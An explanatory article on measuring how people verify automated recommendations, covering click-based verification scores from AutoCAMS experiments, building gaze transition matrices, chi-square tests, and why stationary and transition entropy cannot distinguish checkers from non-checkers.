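# Gaze transitions, transition entropy and cross-checking glances as measures of how people verify automated recommendations

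## What does it mean to check an automated recommendation, and why look at gaze?

Gaze transition measures describe how a person's eyes move from one part of a display to another. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, compute them from eye-tracker recordings. One use is to find out whether people look at the evidence before acting on an automated recommendation. There are three kinds of measure: tables of how often gaze moves between each pair of regions, entropy measures of how predictable those moves are, and counts of glances back and forth between a recommendation and its evidence.

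An automated aid is any system that gives a person a recommendation, a classification or an alarm, with or without machine learning. In their review of research on computer-assisted monitoring and decision making, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe the advice of such tools as non-binding. Checking matters because the person can still reject the advice.

### An alarm, some gauges and a second job

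AutoCAMS 2.0, a laboratory simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, puts everything involved in checking an automated recommendation on one screen. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run it, 42 with an automated aid and 14 without. The simulated system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor fails. Then a master alarm turns on, and in the aided versions a panel called AFIRA displays a diagnosis of the fault.

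The screen also shows tank levels, flow readings and a history graph for each subsystem. The student has two unrelated tasks as well: writing down the carbon dioxide value every 60 seconds, and clicking as fast as possible on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute. After settling on a diagnosis, the student sends a repair order, and the repair takes 60 seconds. If the order was wrong, the alarm stays on and the student has to find the right one.

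The gauges and graphs are the raw data, the evidence a person can use to judge the recommendation independently of the aid. In other settings the raw data might be medical images, case records or the source text behind a summary. Verification means inspecting the raw data needed to judge a recommendation before acting on it. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, or following any recommendation, even a correct one, without the checking the situation calls for.

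### Why the answer does not reveal the check

Suppose two students face the same alarm, and AFIRA correctly diagnoses a leaking oxygen valve. One sends the repair order at once. The other first looks up the oxygen tank level and the flow reading, sees that both fit a leak, and then sends the same order. Because the orders are identical, they don't show which student checked the diagnosis.

People's answers don't show whether they checked an aid unless the aid is wrong, and a useful aid is seldom wrong. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three blocks of work and then a false one. The aided groups got about 100% of the first 18 faults right, as would be expected whether they checked carefully or never looked at a gauge. Even the nineteenth answer was hard to interpret. Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the false diagnosis, but one of the 14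 students without an aid also got that fault wrong. And a student who rejected the false diagnosis out of a general dislike of the machine would also have looked like a careful checker on that trial.

Decision time is a weak measure of checking because a person can spend the seconds after an alarm on the raw data, on another task or on nothing in particular. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), students who had seen the aid fail at the start of a session inspected 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to decide.

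Researchers can also ask people whether they check. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Their answers had no detectable association with how much they said they trusted the chatbot (r = 0.01), which is a reason to be cautious about inferring checking from trust. But a single question about a general habit cannot show whether someone checked a particular answer. Some researchers also use gaze to measure trust, which Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe as a latent variable that can only be inferred. Whether a person checked is a separate question that is easier to answer.

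### Scoring checks by clicks

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology found a way to observe checking without an eye tracker. In AutoCAMS, the gauges and graphs are blank until the operator clicks on them, and each reading then stays visible for 10 seconds. The computer records which raw data each student opens and when.

The clever part is the denominator. For every fault the researchers worked out, by task analysis, which readings a person needs in order to settle the diagnosis. The simplest faults take two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest take two readings plus two interventions in the system, because the readings alone leave two diagnoses open. The score for one recommendation is then:

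verification score = necessary steps completed between the alarm and the first repair order ÷ necessary steps for that fault

A score of 0 means no check at all, and 1 means a complete one.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a version with a broader denominator, all the readings relevant to the diagnosis. Their 23 students opened 60% of these on average. At the end of the session the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. On the first nine faults, which the aid had diagnosed correctly, the students who later caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, and those who missed it had opened 49%. The click score therefore showed a difference between students on trials where the advice was correct and agreeing with it could not distinguish them.

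The choice of denominator matters a good deal. Manzey and colleagues computed the score both ways. Across the three blocks with the aid, students opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings, and a researcher with only that figure would conclude that they were getting careless. But their share of the strictly necessary readings held steady, at 93.5% on average. They had learned which checks they could drop. (For the same reason, nobody should set this 93.5% beside the 60% in the earlier study and conclude that the later students were more diligent.)

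The score fell as faults became harder to check, from 97.6% for faults that took two readings to 93.1% for those that took three or four and 91.1% for those that also needed interventions. The drop on the hardest faults came mostly from students whose aid automatically carried out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. Most of these students opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the interventions.

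A full score does not guarantee a right decision. Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was false, so a person can have a reading on the screen without taking it in. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of the students who made this error had done a complete check.

The drawback of this method is that checking a hidden gauge takes more effort than glancing at an open one. The person has to decide that the reading is worth having, move a hand and click, then remember the reading while opening the next gauge, because each one goes blank after 10 seconds. This probably makes people check less than they would if they only had to look. The fall from 97.6% to 91.1% as the number of steps grew is consistent with this, but the harder faults also demanded more thought, and these experiments never tested the same faults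 with the gauges left open.

The log is also incomplete because AFIRA's message needs no click, so it doesn't record when a student goes back from the tank level to reread the diagnosis. A click also doesn't show how much of the 10 seconds the student spent looking at the reading. On a display whose gauges are always in view, people can check them without clicking, so a click log would not record any of those checks.

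### How much checking is enough?

The idea that a claim about poor checking needs a standard to judge it against owes much to Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki. Researchers use the word "complacency" for insufficient monitoring or checking of an automated system. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal when the fault may lie in poor system design. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes the passage.

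They argue, roughly, that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, and the best way to divide the looks depends on how often each thing goes wrong and how serious a miss would be. Even a person who follows the best schedule perfectly will miss some failures. Suppose that schedule allows one brief look at the automated system every 20 seconds, and a failure stays visible for 8 seconds. The chance that a look falls within those 8 seconds is 8/20, or 40%, so an ideal operator misses 60% of such failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than the optimal rate. Moray calls sampling at the optimal rate "eutactic"; complacent operators sample less often than that, and sceptical ones more often.

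The wording matters because looking away from the automation might well be the right thing to do in the conditions where complacency occurs. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the argument to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the most efficient one, which has the lowest penalty. Data from earlier experiments showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this measure. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made it less efficient.

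For a single recommendation, one can write a simple version of the standard as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, L the loss from following it when it is wrong, and c the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking pays when

pL > c

In the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment, p was 1 in 19. If the loss is just one more 60-second repair, pL is about 3 seconds, less than it takes to open two to four gauges. Judged on time alone, skipping the check would have been sensible. Complete checking is still a fair standard for that experiment, because the researchers had warned the students to check each diagnosis, the students could not know how rarely the aid would fail, and a crew short of oxygen would not count its losses in seconds. But these reasons depend on the experiment's instructions and imagined stakes, so they don't apply to every workplace with an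 automated aid.

Checking can be judged by two standards. The Berlin click score uses the evidence needed to settle whether a diagnosis is right. Moray and Inagaki's argument concerns how often it is worth gathering evidence when other work is waiting. A person can fall short of a complete check and still divide attention well. The value of a check also depends on the model. In the inequality above, a more reliable aid needs fewer checks, while in the flight-simulation model the optimal strategy was the same regardless of reliability. A researcher who calls people complacent should state which standard they fell short of and what costs it included.

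### From clicks to gaze

An eye tracker records where a person is looking many times a second, without requiring them to click on anything. The eye moves across a screen in jumps, separated by short rests called fixations, when it is nearly still and takes in detail. To analyse a recording, the researcher divides the display into areas of interest (AOIs) and assigns each fixation to one of them. In AutoCAMS, AFIRA's message could be one AOI, the oxygen tank level another, and the entry field for carbon dioxide values a third.

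An unbroken run of fixations in one AOI counts as one visit. If a student fixates the diagnosis twice, then the tank level three times, then the diagnosis once more, the six fixations make three visits. Dwell share is the proportion of viewing time that a person spends in one AOI. If the student spends 1.2 of 2.4 seconds on the tank level, its dwell share is 50%.

Researchers already record gaze on displays with this mixture of tasks. For instance, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tracked people's eyes in a multitask flight simulation with an imperfect alarm in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*. Gaze recordings capture the returns to the aid's message that a click log misses, and the raw data are no harder to reach. But they have no built-in denominator. The work with clicks suggests four requirements that a gaze index should meet before researchers treat it as a measure of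 verification.

To measure checking from gaze, researchers have to identify which gauges show the raw data needed to verify the recommendation. Faults in AutoCAMS 2.0 arise only in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems, so a student who looks at the carbon dioxide value is normally doing the separate task of recording it every 60 seconds. A single area of interest (AOI) around all the gauges would count that look as checking.

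A measure of checking has to take into account the order of events. A student who looks at the tank level five seconds before the alarm cannot be checking AFIRA's diagnosis, because AFIRA has not made it yet. Manzey and colleagues therefore counted only what students opened between the alarm and the first repair order. Dwell share over a whole session ignores this timing. Two students could each look at the gauges for 30% of the session and get the same score, even if one looked during quiet periods and the other after each alarm.

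The index also has to be tied to a particular recommendation. During training, Bahner and colleagues gave half of their students an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults. In the two minutes before each later fault, while the aid was reporting nothing wrong, these students opened 19.06 readings a minute, compared with 14.43 for the others. But when a diagnosis appeared, they checked it no more thoroughly than the others did. A researcher who averaged looks at the gauges over the whole session would have wrongly concluded that these students were better at verifying the aid's advice.

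Finally, a researcher must compare the index with a standard for how much checking the recommendation needed. Looking at two gauges can be enough to check a simple fault but not a harder one. Without such a standard, a researcher can report that one group looked back and forth more than another, but not whether either group checked enough.

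## How is a gaze recording turned into a transition matrix?

A transition matrix is a table with one row and one column for each AOI. Each cell holds the number of times gaze moved from the row's AOI to the column's AOI, or the probability of that move. To build one, a researcher finds the fixations, labels each with an AOI, merges consecutive fixations on the same AOI into visits, counts the moves between AOIs and divides each count by its row total. Each step involves a choice, and some choices change the matrix as much as a real difference in checking would.

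Two hypothetical operators, V and N, each work for five minutes at a display with three AOIs: the aid's output (A), the raw data (D) and an unrelated task (T). Each makes 110 transitions.

### From eye positions to labelled fixations

An eye tracker records eye positions, often 150 or 250 times a second, and software then finds the fixations among them. *Temporal Methods for Eye Movement Analysis* (Bischof, Anderson and Kingstone, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One looks for positions that stay close together, for example within 2.5 to 3 degrees of visual angle for at least 80 milliseconds. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) The other finds the fast jumps by their speed and treats the steady stretches between them as fixations.

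The minimum fixation duration affects the transition counts. Krejtz, Duchowski and colleagues (2016), in *Gaze Transitions when Learning with Multimedia*, accepted fixations as short as 50 milliseconds. Suppose V's eyes stop on T for 60 milliseconds on the way from the recommendation (A) to the data (D). A researcher using a 50-millisecond minimum records two moves, from A to T and from T to D, while one using an 80-millisecond minimum records a single move from A to D.

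Each fixation then gets the label of the AOI it falls in. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, advise researchers to draw AOIs that don't overlap, so that each fixation belongs to at most one. They also recommend a margin around each object at least as wide as the tracker's error, which is typically about half a degree even for accurate trackers. If a small gauge sits right beside the aid's message, an error of that size can cause a look at the gauge to be labeled as a look at the aid. They suggest rerunning the analysis with slightly different AOIs to see whether the result holds. They also warn that a label shows where someone looked, not what the person took in, a limit that also applies to the click score.

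Some fixations fall outside every AOI. Hooge's group labels them "none", and the researcher then has to decide whether to include "none" as a state in the matrix. Krejtz's group gave the white space on the page its own AOI. *Preschoolers’ early gaze exploration in virtual preschool classrooms* instead removes stretches outside the AOIs and joins the AOIs on either side, so a look at a block, then outside every AOI, then at a window becomes a direct transition from block to window.

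Suppose that on 10 of V's 45 moves from A to D, the eyes rest for a moment on a blank part of the screen. If the researcher joins the AOIs on either side, 45 of V's 50 departures from A lead to D, or 90%. If the blank area has its own row and column, only 35 of them do, or 70%. (Joining also creates a trap: a look at A, then at the blank area, then at A again leaves two As in a row, which the researcher has to merge into one visit.)

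Time spent outside the AOIs can be informative. Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, tracked the eyes of 36 pilots during a simulated instrument approach in poor visibility. The most frequent scan patterns of the pilots who flew it badly contained over 60% more moves into and out of the undefined area than those of the pilots who flew it well. Treating the AOIs before and after each gap as consecutive would have hidden this difference.

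### Merging fixations into visits

Hooge and Camps (2013), in *Scan path entropy and arrow plots*, write each recording as a string of letters, one per fixation, and then remove consecutive repeats. AAABCDDT becomes ABCDT, and each remaining letter stands for one visit. Without this step, the matrix also counts moves from an AOI to itself, which appear on the main diagonal and are usually numerous. In *Gaze Information Channel in Cognitive Comprehension of Poster Reading*, a matrix of about 1,200 fixations on posters with three AOIs has its larger numbers on the diagonal, because people explore one part of a poster before they move to the next.

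Whether the researcher merges repeated fixations or keeps them changes every row probability. Of V's 50 departures from A, 45 lead to D, so with merged visits the probability of moving from A to D is 45/50, or 0.90. If each visit consists of three fixations and the researcher keeps the repeats, the 50 visits add 100 moves from A to A. The row total rises to 150, and the probability drops to 45/150, or 0.30. If the aid's message were longer and took five fixations to read, the probability would be 45/250, or 0.18. V goes from the recommendation to the data 45 times in all three cases. A researcher who kept the repeats and compared a terse aid with a wordy one could conclude that people check the wordy one less, when they only read it for longer. The entropy measures also change, since researchers compute them from the same matrix.

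Keeping the repeats makes sense for some questions. Krejtz's group kept them because they wanted to know how carefully students read each line of a text. *Just-in-time*, a study of gaze during natural actions, sets the diagonal to zero because repeated fixations on one region were not of interest. To measure verification, researchers need to know where gaze goes after it leaves the recommendation, so merged visits are the better choice. Researchers can report reading time separately as dwell share.

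Merging is even more important when a researcher labels every recorded eye position rather than just the fixations. A half-second visit contains 75 positions at 150 samples per second and 125 at 250 samples per second, so without merging, the transition probabilities would depend on the eye tracker's sampling rate.

### Counts and row probabilities

With the visits in order, the researcher counts how often each AOI follows each other AOI. The row probability is then:

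p(next AOI is j, given that gaze is now in i) = moves from i to j ÷ all moves out of i

The table gives the counts for both operators, with the row probabilities in brackets.

| | to A | to D | to T | all departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, from A | – | 45 (0.90) | 5 (0.10) | 50 |
| V, from D | 45 (0.90) | – | 5 (0.10) | 50 |
| V, from T | 5 (0.50) | 5 (0.50) | – | 10 |
| N, from A | – | 5 (0.10) | 45 (0.90) | 50 |
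| N, from D | 5 (0.50) | – | 5 (0.50) | 10 |
| N, from T | 45 (0.90) | 5 (0.10) | – | 50 |

Over five minutes, V looks mostly back and forth between the recommendation and the data and turns to the other task only ten times, while N looks mostly back and forth between the recommendation and the other task and turns to the data only ten times. When V looks away from the recommendation, the next look is at the data nine times out of ten, compared with one time out of ten for N.

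Row probabilities don't show how many transitions they are based on. N left the data only ten times, so the 0.50 probability of moving from the data to the recommendation reflects less cross-checking than it suggests.

Bischof and colleagues point out that adding or removing an AOI also changes the transition probabilities. Suppose a researcher cares only about the aid and the data, drops T, and joins the visits on either side of each gap. With two AOIs and merged visits, gaze that leaves A can only move to D. The probability of moving from A to D is then 1 for both V and N, so the row probabilities no longer show the difference between them.

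### With three AOIs, the visit counts already give the answer

V's table has 90 moves between A and D, and N's has 10. With three AOIs, simpler measures also capture this difference.

Every visit starts with a move into an AOI and ends with a move out of it. So, as *Gaze Information Channel in Van Gogh’s Paintings* notes, each AOI has as many entries as exits, apart from the start and end of the recording. The number of moves that touch an AOI is therefore twice the number of visits to it. Write AD for the moves between A and D in either direction, AT and DT likewise, and v for the number of visits:

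2v(A) = AD + AT

2v(D) = AD + DT

2v(T) = AT + DT

Adding the equations for A and D, subtracting the one for T and halving the result gives

AD = v(A) + v(D) − v(T)

The formula gives 50 + 50 − 10 = 90 for V and 50 + 10 − 50 = 10 for N. The start and end of the recording can shift the result by one at most. For instance, if V begins and ends on A, there are 51 visits to A, and the formula gives 91.

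The number of visits an operator made to each of the three AOIs therefore determines the number of moves between the recommendation and the data. Reporting that V moved between the recommendation and the data nine times as often as N adds nothing to the fact that V visited the data 50 times and the other task 10 times, while N did the reverse.

A fourth AOI removes the limit. Suppose two people each visit A, D, T and a map 25 times. One alternates between A and D until those visits run out, then between T and the map, which makes 49 moves between A and D. The other alternates between A and T, then between D and the map, and never moves between A and D. Their visit counts are identical, so the transitions add information that the counts lack. In practice, the fourth AOI could be made by splitting the data into the gauges that bear on the current recommendation and those that don't.

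Fu and colleagues studied pilots who could look at six instruments and an outside view. On the final approach, good and poor performers did not differ significantly in how they divided their fixations or viewing time among these AOIs. But the sequence from the attitude indicator to the slip indicator to the turn indicator was 35.7 percentage points more common among the poor performers. Fu and colleagues present such differences as descriptive. They had also switched off the flight director, the display that would have shown pilots what to do, so their result is about how people combine instruments and applies to checking an aid only by analogy.

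Direction also adds information, though with three AOIs it adds only one number. If gaze goes from A to D more often than it comes back, the surplus has to continue from D to T and from T to A, because entries and exits must balance. Suppose one operator circles from the recommendation to the data to the other task 50 times, and another circles the opposite way 50 times. Both make 50 moves between A and D, but the first reads the recommendation and then looks at the data, while the second goes from the recommendation straight to the other task. Hooge and Camps show such differences by subtracting the moves in one direction from the moves in the other. For V and N, every difference is zero because each of them moves equally often both ways.

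The researcher can also count only the transitions that occur after a recommendation appears and before the person responds. The formula still holds inside that window, but visits to the data at that moment are themselves evidence of checking. With 110 transitions in five minutes, gaze changes AOI every 2.7 seconds on average, so a ten-second window contains only about four transitions, and the researcher has to combine data from many recommendations to fill a matrix.

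### Is a transition more frequent than chance?

With four or more AOIs, a researcher can ask whether gaze moves between the aid and the data more often than the number of visits to each would predict. The usual tool is a chi-square test of independence, which compares each count with an expected count:

expected moves from i to j = row total of i × column total of j ÷ all transitions

In V's table, the expected number of moves from A to D is 50 × 50 ÷ 110, or 22.7. V made 45, but this excess isn't evidence of a preference, because the formula also predicts 22.7 moves from A to A, and merging has removed all of those. Applied to V's whole table, the test gives a chi-square of 90 with 4 degrees of freedom, which is highly significant even though there is no pattern to find. Any shuffle of V's visits that never puts the same AOI twice in a row would still produce about 90 moves between A and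 D.

Researchers can correct for this by leaving out the diagonal and fitting expected counts to the remaining cells so that the counts still add up to the row and column totals. Statisticians call this a test of quasi-independence. For V, it gives an expected count of 45 moves from A to D, so there is no excess. Researchers can get much the same protection by shuffling the visits a few thousand times, never allowing the same area twice in a row, and comparing the real count with the shuffled ones.

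Recordings often contain thousands of transitions, and with so many, even a slight departure from chance is statistically significant. *Robotic gaze and human views*, a paper on a robot that averts its gaze, reports a significant chi-square of 974 for a table of gaze transitions, but Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, was only 0.108.

### Panel transitions in a counselling tool

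In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on people working with AI output. CAIA is a tool for counsellors who answer clients by email. A language model summarises the client's messages, suggests hypotheses about the client's situation and proposes next steps. The emails stay on the left of the screen, and the AI output is on the right in panels, only one of which can be open at a time. For four weeks, 34 professional counsellors used the tool with trained students playing clients, and 31 of the counsellors let the researchers track their browser activity. The software logged which panels they opened but did not record their gaze.

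The log contained 741 transitions between eight panels, including two ordinary ones for notes and annotations. Counsellors mostly opened the panels in their on-screen order. To find moves that were more than browsing, the researchers excluded the diagonal and the two lines of cells beside it, which left 42 of the 64 cells. They computed expected counts from the row and column totals and tested each remaining cell. With 42 tests at the 5% level, about two would be significant by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

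Seven transitions were more frequent than expected, and four of these formed two two-way loops. Counsellors moved between the overview of the client's current situation and the hypotheses 18 times in one direction and 11 in the other. They moved between the suggested methods and their own notes 26 times in one direction and 16 in the other. Steigerwald's group think the first loop shows counsellors going back and forth between factual evidence and interpretation.

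There are reasons to doubt this. The overview received 12.7% of all panel openings and the hypotheses 15.8%. If all 741 transitions had simply followed those shares, there would have been about 15 moves in each direction, close to the 18 and 11 in the log. The loop therefore seems unusually frequent only when compared with the smaller set of moves left after the researchers excluded those between neighbouring panels, and they mention no adjustment of the expected counts for the excluded cells. The layout may also explain part of the pattern. Six of the seven transitions skip exactly one panel, as would happen if people worked through a list and passed over an item. In the loop with the notes, the skipped panel was annotations, which received 36 of 1,128 openings. The researchers had also asked the counsellors to write their feedback on the tool in the notes.

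The larger problem for studying verification is that the overview is itself AI output. The raw data are the client's emails, which were on screen the whole time, so a counsellor could check a hypothesis against them without opening anything, and the log would not record it. The study is therefore a useful example of the test, but it relates to checking only by analogy. With an eye tracker and an AOI around the emails, the same analysis could measure checking directly.

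### Comparing matrices between conditions

The test in the counselling study treats the 741 transitions as independent, although they came from only 31 people. One counsellor who made many transitions and had a particular habit could account for much of a loop. The same problem arises when a researcher compares how much people check under different conditions, such as with a more or less reliable aid.

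One solution is a permutation test. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses one on coded conversations, rather than gaze, to compare students who worked with a supportive AI, a contrarian AI or neither. The test shuffles the condition labels 1,000 times, recomputes the row probabilities after each shuffle, and counts how often a given cell shows a difference at least as large as the real one. For gaze data, the shuffle should reassign whole people rather than single transitions, because one person's transitions tend to resemble each other.

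Resampling can also show which transitions are stable. *Transition Network Analysis* (2024) repeatedly resampled data on how students learn and kept the transitions that appeared consistently. This removed 42 transitions, most of them rare, with an average probability of 0.03. Removing rare transitions could be a mistake in a study of overreliance, because the researcher is looking for people who rarely go from the recommendation to the data, and the rarity of that transition is the evidence.

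Other methods reduce the comparison to a single number. *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (2015) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another and is zero when they are the same. For the moves out of A, the divergence between V and N is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

This is a large difference, but the number does not show which operator looks at the data. The formula also fails by dividing by zero when one person makes a move that never occurs in the other's recording.

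Krejtz and colleagues computed a separate matrix for each of their 43 students, reduced each matrix to its entropy, and compared the average entropies using ordinary statistics. Each student therefore counted once, regardless of how many transitions they made. Cao and Sweetser (2026), in *Strategic Gaze*, also used a matrix for each person. They divided the screen of a card game into six AOIs and compared wins with losses among 32 players. Players made more gaze transitions involving the regions for taking action when they won. Neither study involved an automated recommendation.

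A separate matrix for each person holds few transitions. Krejtz's group used ten AOIs and kept the diagonal, so each student's matrix had 100 cells. Students with the interactive version of the page spent an average of 39 seconds on it, with fixations of about a third of a second. That allows about 120 fixations, or roughly one per cell. Probabilities based on so little data are mostly noise. A researcher measuring checking therefore needs to keep the number of AOIs small, but above three. With merged visits, four AOIs give 12 cells and ten give 90.

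## What do the entropy indices measure, and what do they miss?

Entropy reduces a transition matrix to one number, whether the matrix has 6 cells or 90. In information theory, it measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In eye-tracking research, stationary gaze entropy (SGE) measures how evenly a person's gaze is spread over the AOIs, and gaze transition entropy (GTE) measures how uncertain the next AOI is, given the current one.

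Both indices describe how regular a person's gaze is without accounting for what the AOIs contain. V, who constantly looks from the recommendation to the data, therefore gets the same scores as N, who hardly ever does.

### The two formulas

Let p(i) be the share of visits that go to AOI i, and p(j | i) the row probability of moving from i to j. Then

SGE = − Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

SGE reaches its maximum, the base-2 logarithm of the number of AOIs, when every AOI gets an equal share. For three AOIs the maximum is 1.58 bits. The formula for the transitions is

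GTE = − Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i)

The inner sum is the entropy of one row of the transition matrix. The outer sum averages these entropies across rows, giving more weight to AOIs with more visits.

V's 50, 50 and 10 visits to the recommendation (A), the data (D) and the other task (T) give shares of 0.455, 0.455 and 0.091, so

SGE = 2 × 0.455 × 1.137 + 0.091 × 3.459 ≈ 1.35 bits

From A, V goes to D with probability 0.9 and to T with probability 0.1, which gives that row an entropy of 0.47 bits. The row for D has the same entropy. From T, V is equally likely to go either way, which is a coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit. The weighted average is

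GTE = (100/110) × 0.47 + (10/110) × 1 ≈ 0.52 bits

N's visits divide into 50, 10 and 50, and the rows of N's transition matrix contain the same probabilities as V's in different places. N therefore has the same SGE (1.35 bits) and GTE (0.52 bits) as V, even though 82% of V's transitions are between the recommendation and the data, compared with 9% of N's.

The history of the indices helps to explain why they leave this out. *Random Gazes, Telling Eyes* credits Ellis and Stark (1986) with the idea of quantifying statistical dependencies in gaze. Krejtz, Szmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Entropy-based statistical analysis of eye movement transitions*, and again in a 2015 article, turned it into a method for comparing individuals, and they tried it on people looking at paintings. A painting has no region that the viewer must inspect before acting, so a measure that ignores what each region contains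 loses little. Cao and Sweetser sum up the findings as showing that gaze entropy can vary with a viewer's curiosity and familiarity. (In *Evaluating the efficacy of real time gaze transition entropy*, a later study of 32 people, researchers could not reproduce the 2015 results with the Mona Lisa.)

### Why V and N get the same scores

Suppose a researcher takes V's recording and swaps the names of two AOIs, so that every D becomes a T and every T a D. Each visit share and each row probability is still there, but under a new name. In symbols, if f(i) is the new name of AOI i, then

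p′(f(i)) = p(i) and p′(f(j) | f(i)) = p(j | i)

The formulas for SGE and GTE both add up one term for each AOI or pair of AOIs. Swapping D and T only reorders these terms, so it does not change either index. V's recording with D and T swapped has exactly N's table, so V and N have the same SGE and GTE.

The proof works for any number of AOIs and any renaming of them. For every pattern of checking, there is a pattern of ignoring with the same SGE and GTE, so no threshold on either index, or on both together, can separate people who check from people who don't.

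A rise or fall in GTE also has no fixed meaning for checking. For example, if an operator gradually stops looking at the data, the probability of moving from the recommendation to the data might fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The entropy of moves out of the recommendation would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, then return to 0.47. A researcher who observed only the first half of this decline would conclude that people who check less have higher entropy, while one who observed only the second half would conclude the opposite.

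In published studies, too, higher entropy is not consistently better or worse. Krejtz and colleagues, studying multimedia learning, interpreted lower entropy as more organised switching between text and picture. Cao and Sweetser found slightly higher entropy in players who won than in players who lost. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, treated both extremes as signs of trouble. Their 41 participants took over a simulated car from its automation as the car approached roadworks. The researchers flagged entropy below the 10th percentile for that session as a sign of tunnel vision, and entropy above the 75th as a sign of disorganised search.

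GTE and SGE can have the same values whether or not the operator looks at the data. If gaze alternates strictly between the recommendation and the data, GTE is zero, because the next AOI is always predictable, and SGE is 1 bit. Both values are the same if gaze alternates strictly between the recommendation and the other task. If gaze cycles from the recommendation to the data to the other task in a fixed order, GTE is still zero, but SGE is at its maximum of 1.58 bits.

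With only two AOIs and merged visits, gaze must alternate between them. Every transition therefore has probability 1, so GTE is always zero, and SGE is 1 bit, apart from a tiny difference when the recording begins and ends in the same AOI. Drawing one AOI around the aid and another around the evidence seems the natural design for a study of checking, but it would give every participant the same GTE and practically the same SGE.

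### Several quantities called gaze transition entropy

The formula above is a conditional entropy. It measures the uncertainty that remains about the next AOI once the current one is known. *Measuring inter- and intra-individual differences in visual scan patterns* (Wiebel-Herboth, Krüger and Wollstadt, 2021) defines GTE this way. Other researchers use the name for different quantities or change the scale.

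Sun and colleagues also calculate a conditional entropy, but they divide it by the logarithm of the number of AOIs so that the result lies between 0 and 1. V's 0.52 bits would become 0.33. The division suits recordings that count transitions from an AOI to itself. Merging visits removes those transitions, so gaze that leaves one of three AOIs has only two possible destinations, and GTE can't exceed 1 bit. The normalised maximum is then 0.63, so an operator whose moves were as unpredictable as possible would still seem partly regular.

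In a study of four-person conversations, Dourado, Haddad and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation*, calculate the entropy of pairs and call it GTE. Let p(i, j) be the share of all transitions that go from i to j. Then

pair entropy = − Σ p(i, j) log₂ p(i, j)

For V this gives 1.87 bits, more than three times the conditional entropy. The two are related in a simple way. To know a transition, one has to know where gaze was and then where it went, so

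pair entropy = SGE + GTE

Pair entropy is the sum of two parts (1.35 + 0.52 = 1.87), so it can go up because a person spreads their visits more evenly, even if their moves are just as predictable as before.

The transition entropy in Cao and Sweetser's game study is also a pair entropy, divided by its maximum. The winners averaged 0.76 and the losers 0.74. With six AOIs and no moves from an AOI to itself, there are 30 possible transitions, so the gap of 0.02 is about 0.1 bits. The winners also had a higher SGE, by roughly 0.05 bits on the published averages, so about half of the difference in transition entropy, and perhaps more, reflects how evenly the players spread their gaze.

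In their 2016 study, Krejtz and colleagues used what they called a simplified form of transition entropy. It leaves out the stationary distribution (the long-run share of gaze in each AOI), which their 2014 and 2015 method relied on. Averaging V's three rows without weighting them by visits gives 0.65 bits instead of 0.52, because the row for T, which V seldom visited, then counts as much as the other two.

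Repeated fixations change GTE more than any of these choices. Suppose every visit consists of k fixations and the researcher keeps them all. After each fixation there are now two uncertainties: whether gaze will leave the AOI, and, if it does, where it will go. The result is

GTE with repeats = h(1/k) + GTE of merged visits ÷ k

where h(1/k) is the entropy of an event with probability 1/k. With three fixations per visit, V's GTE is 0.92 + 0.17 = 1.09 bits, most of which comes from uncertainty about when a visit will end. Calculating from individual gaze samples takes this further. V's visits last 2.7 seconds on average, or about 409 samples at 150 samples per second. If all of them had that length, GTE would be 0.03 bits, because the best guess about the next sample is nearly always that the eye hasn't moved. Sun and colleagues worked from gaze samples on a grid of nine AOIs, and their formula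 includes moves from an AOI to itself.

The table shows how far these choices move the result for one recording. N's values are the same as V's throughout.

| Calculation | Result for V |
|---|---|
| Conditional entropy, merged visits | 0.52 bits |
| The same, divided by log₂ 3 | 0.33 |
| Unweighted average of the rows | 0.65 bits |
| Pair entropy, merged visits | 1.87 bits |
| The same, divided by log₂ 6 | 0.72 |
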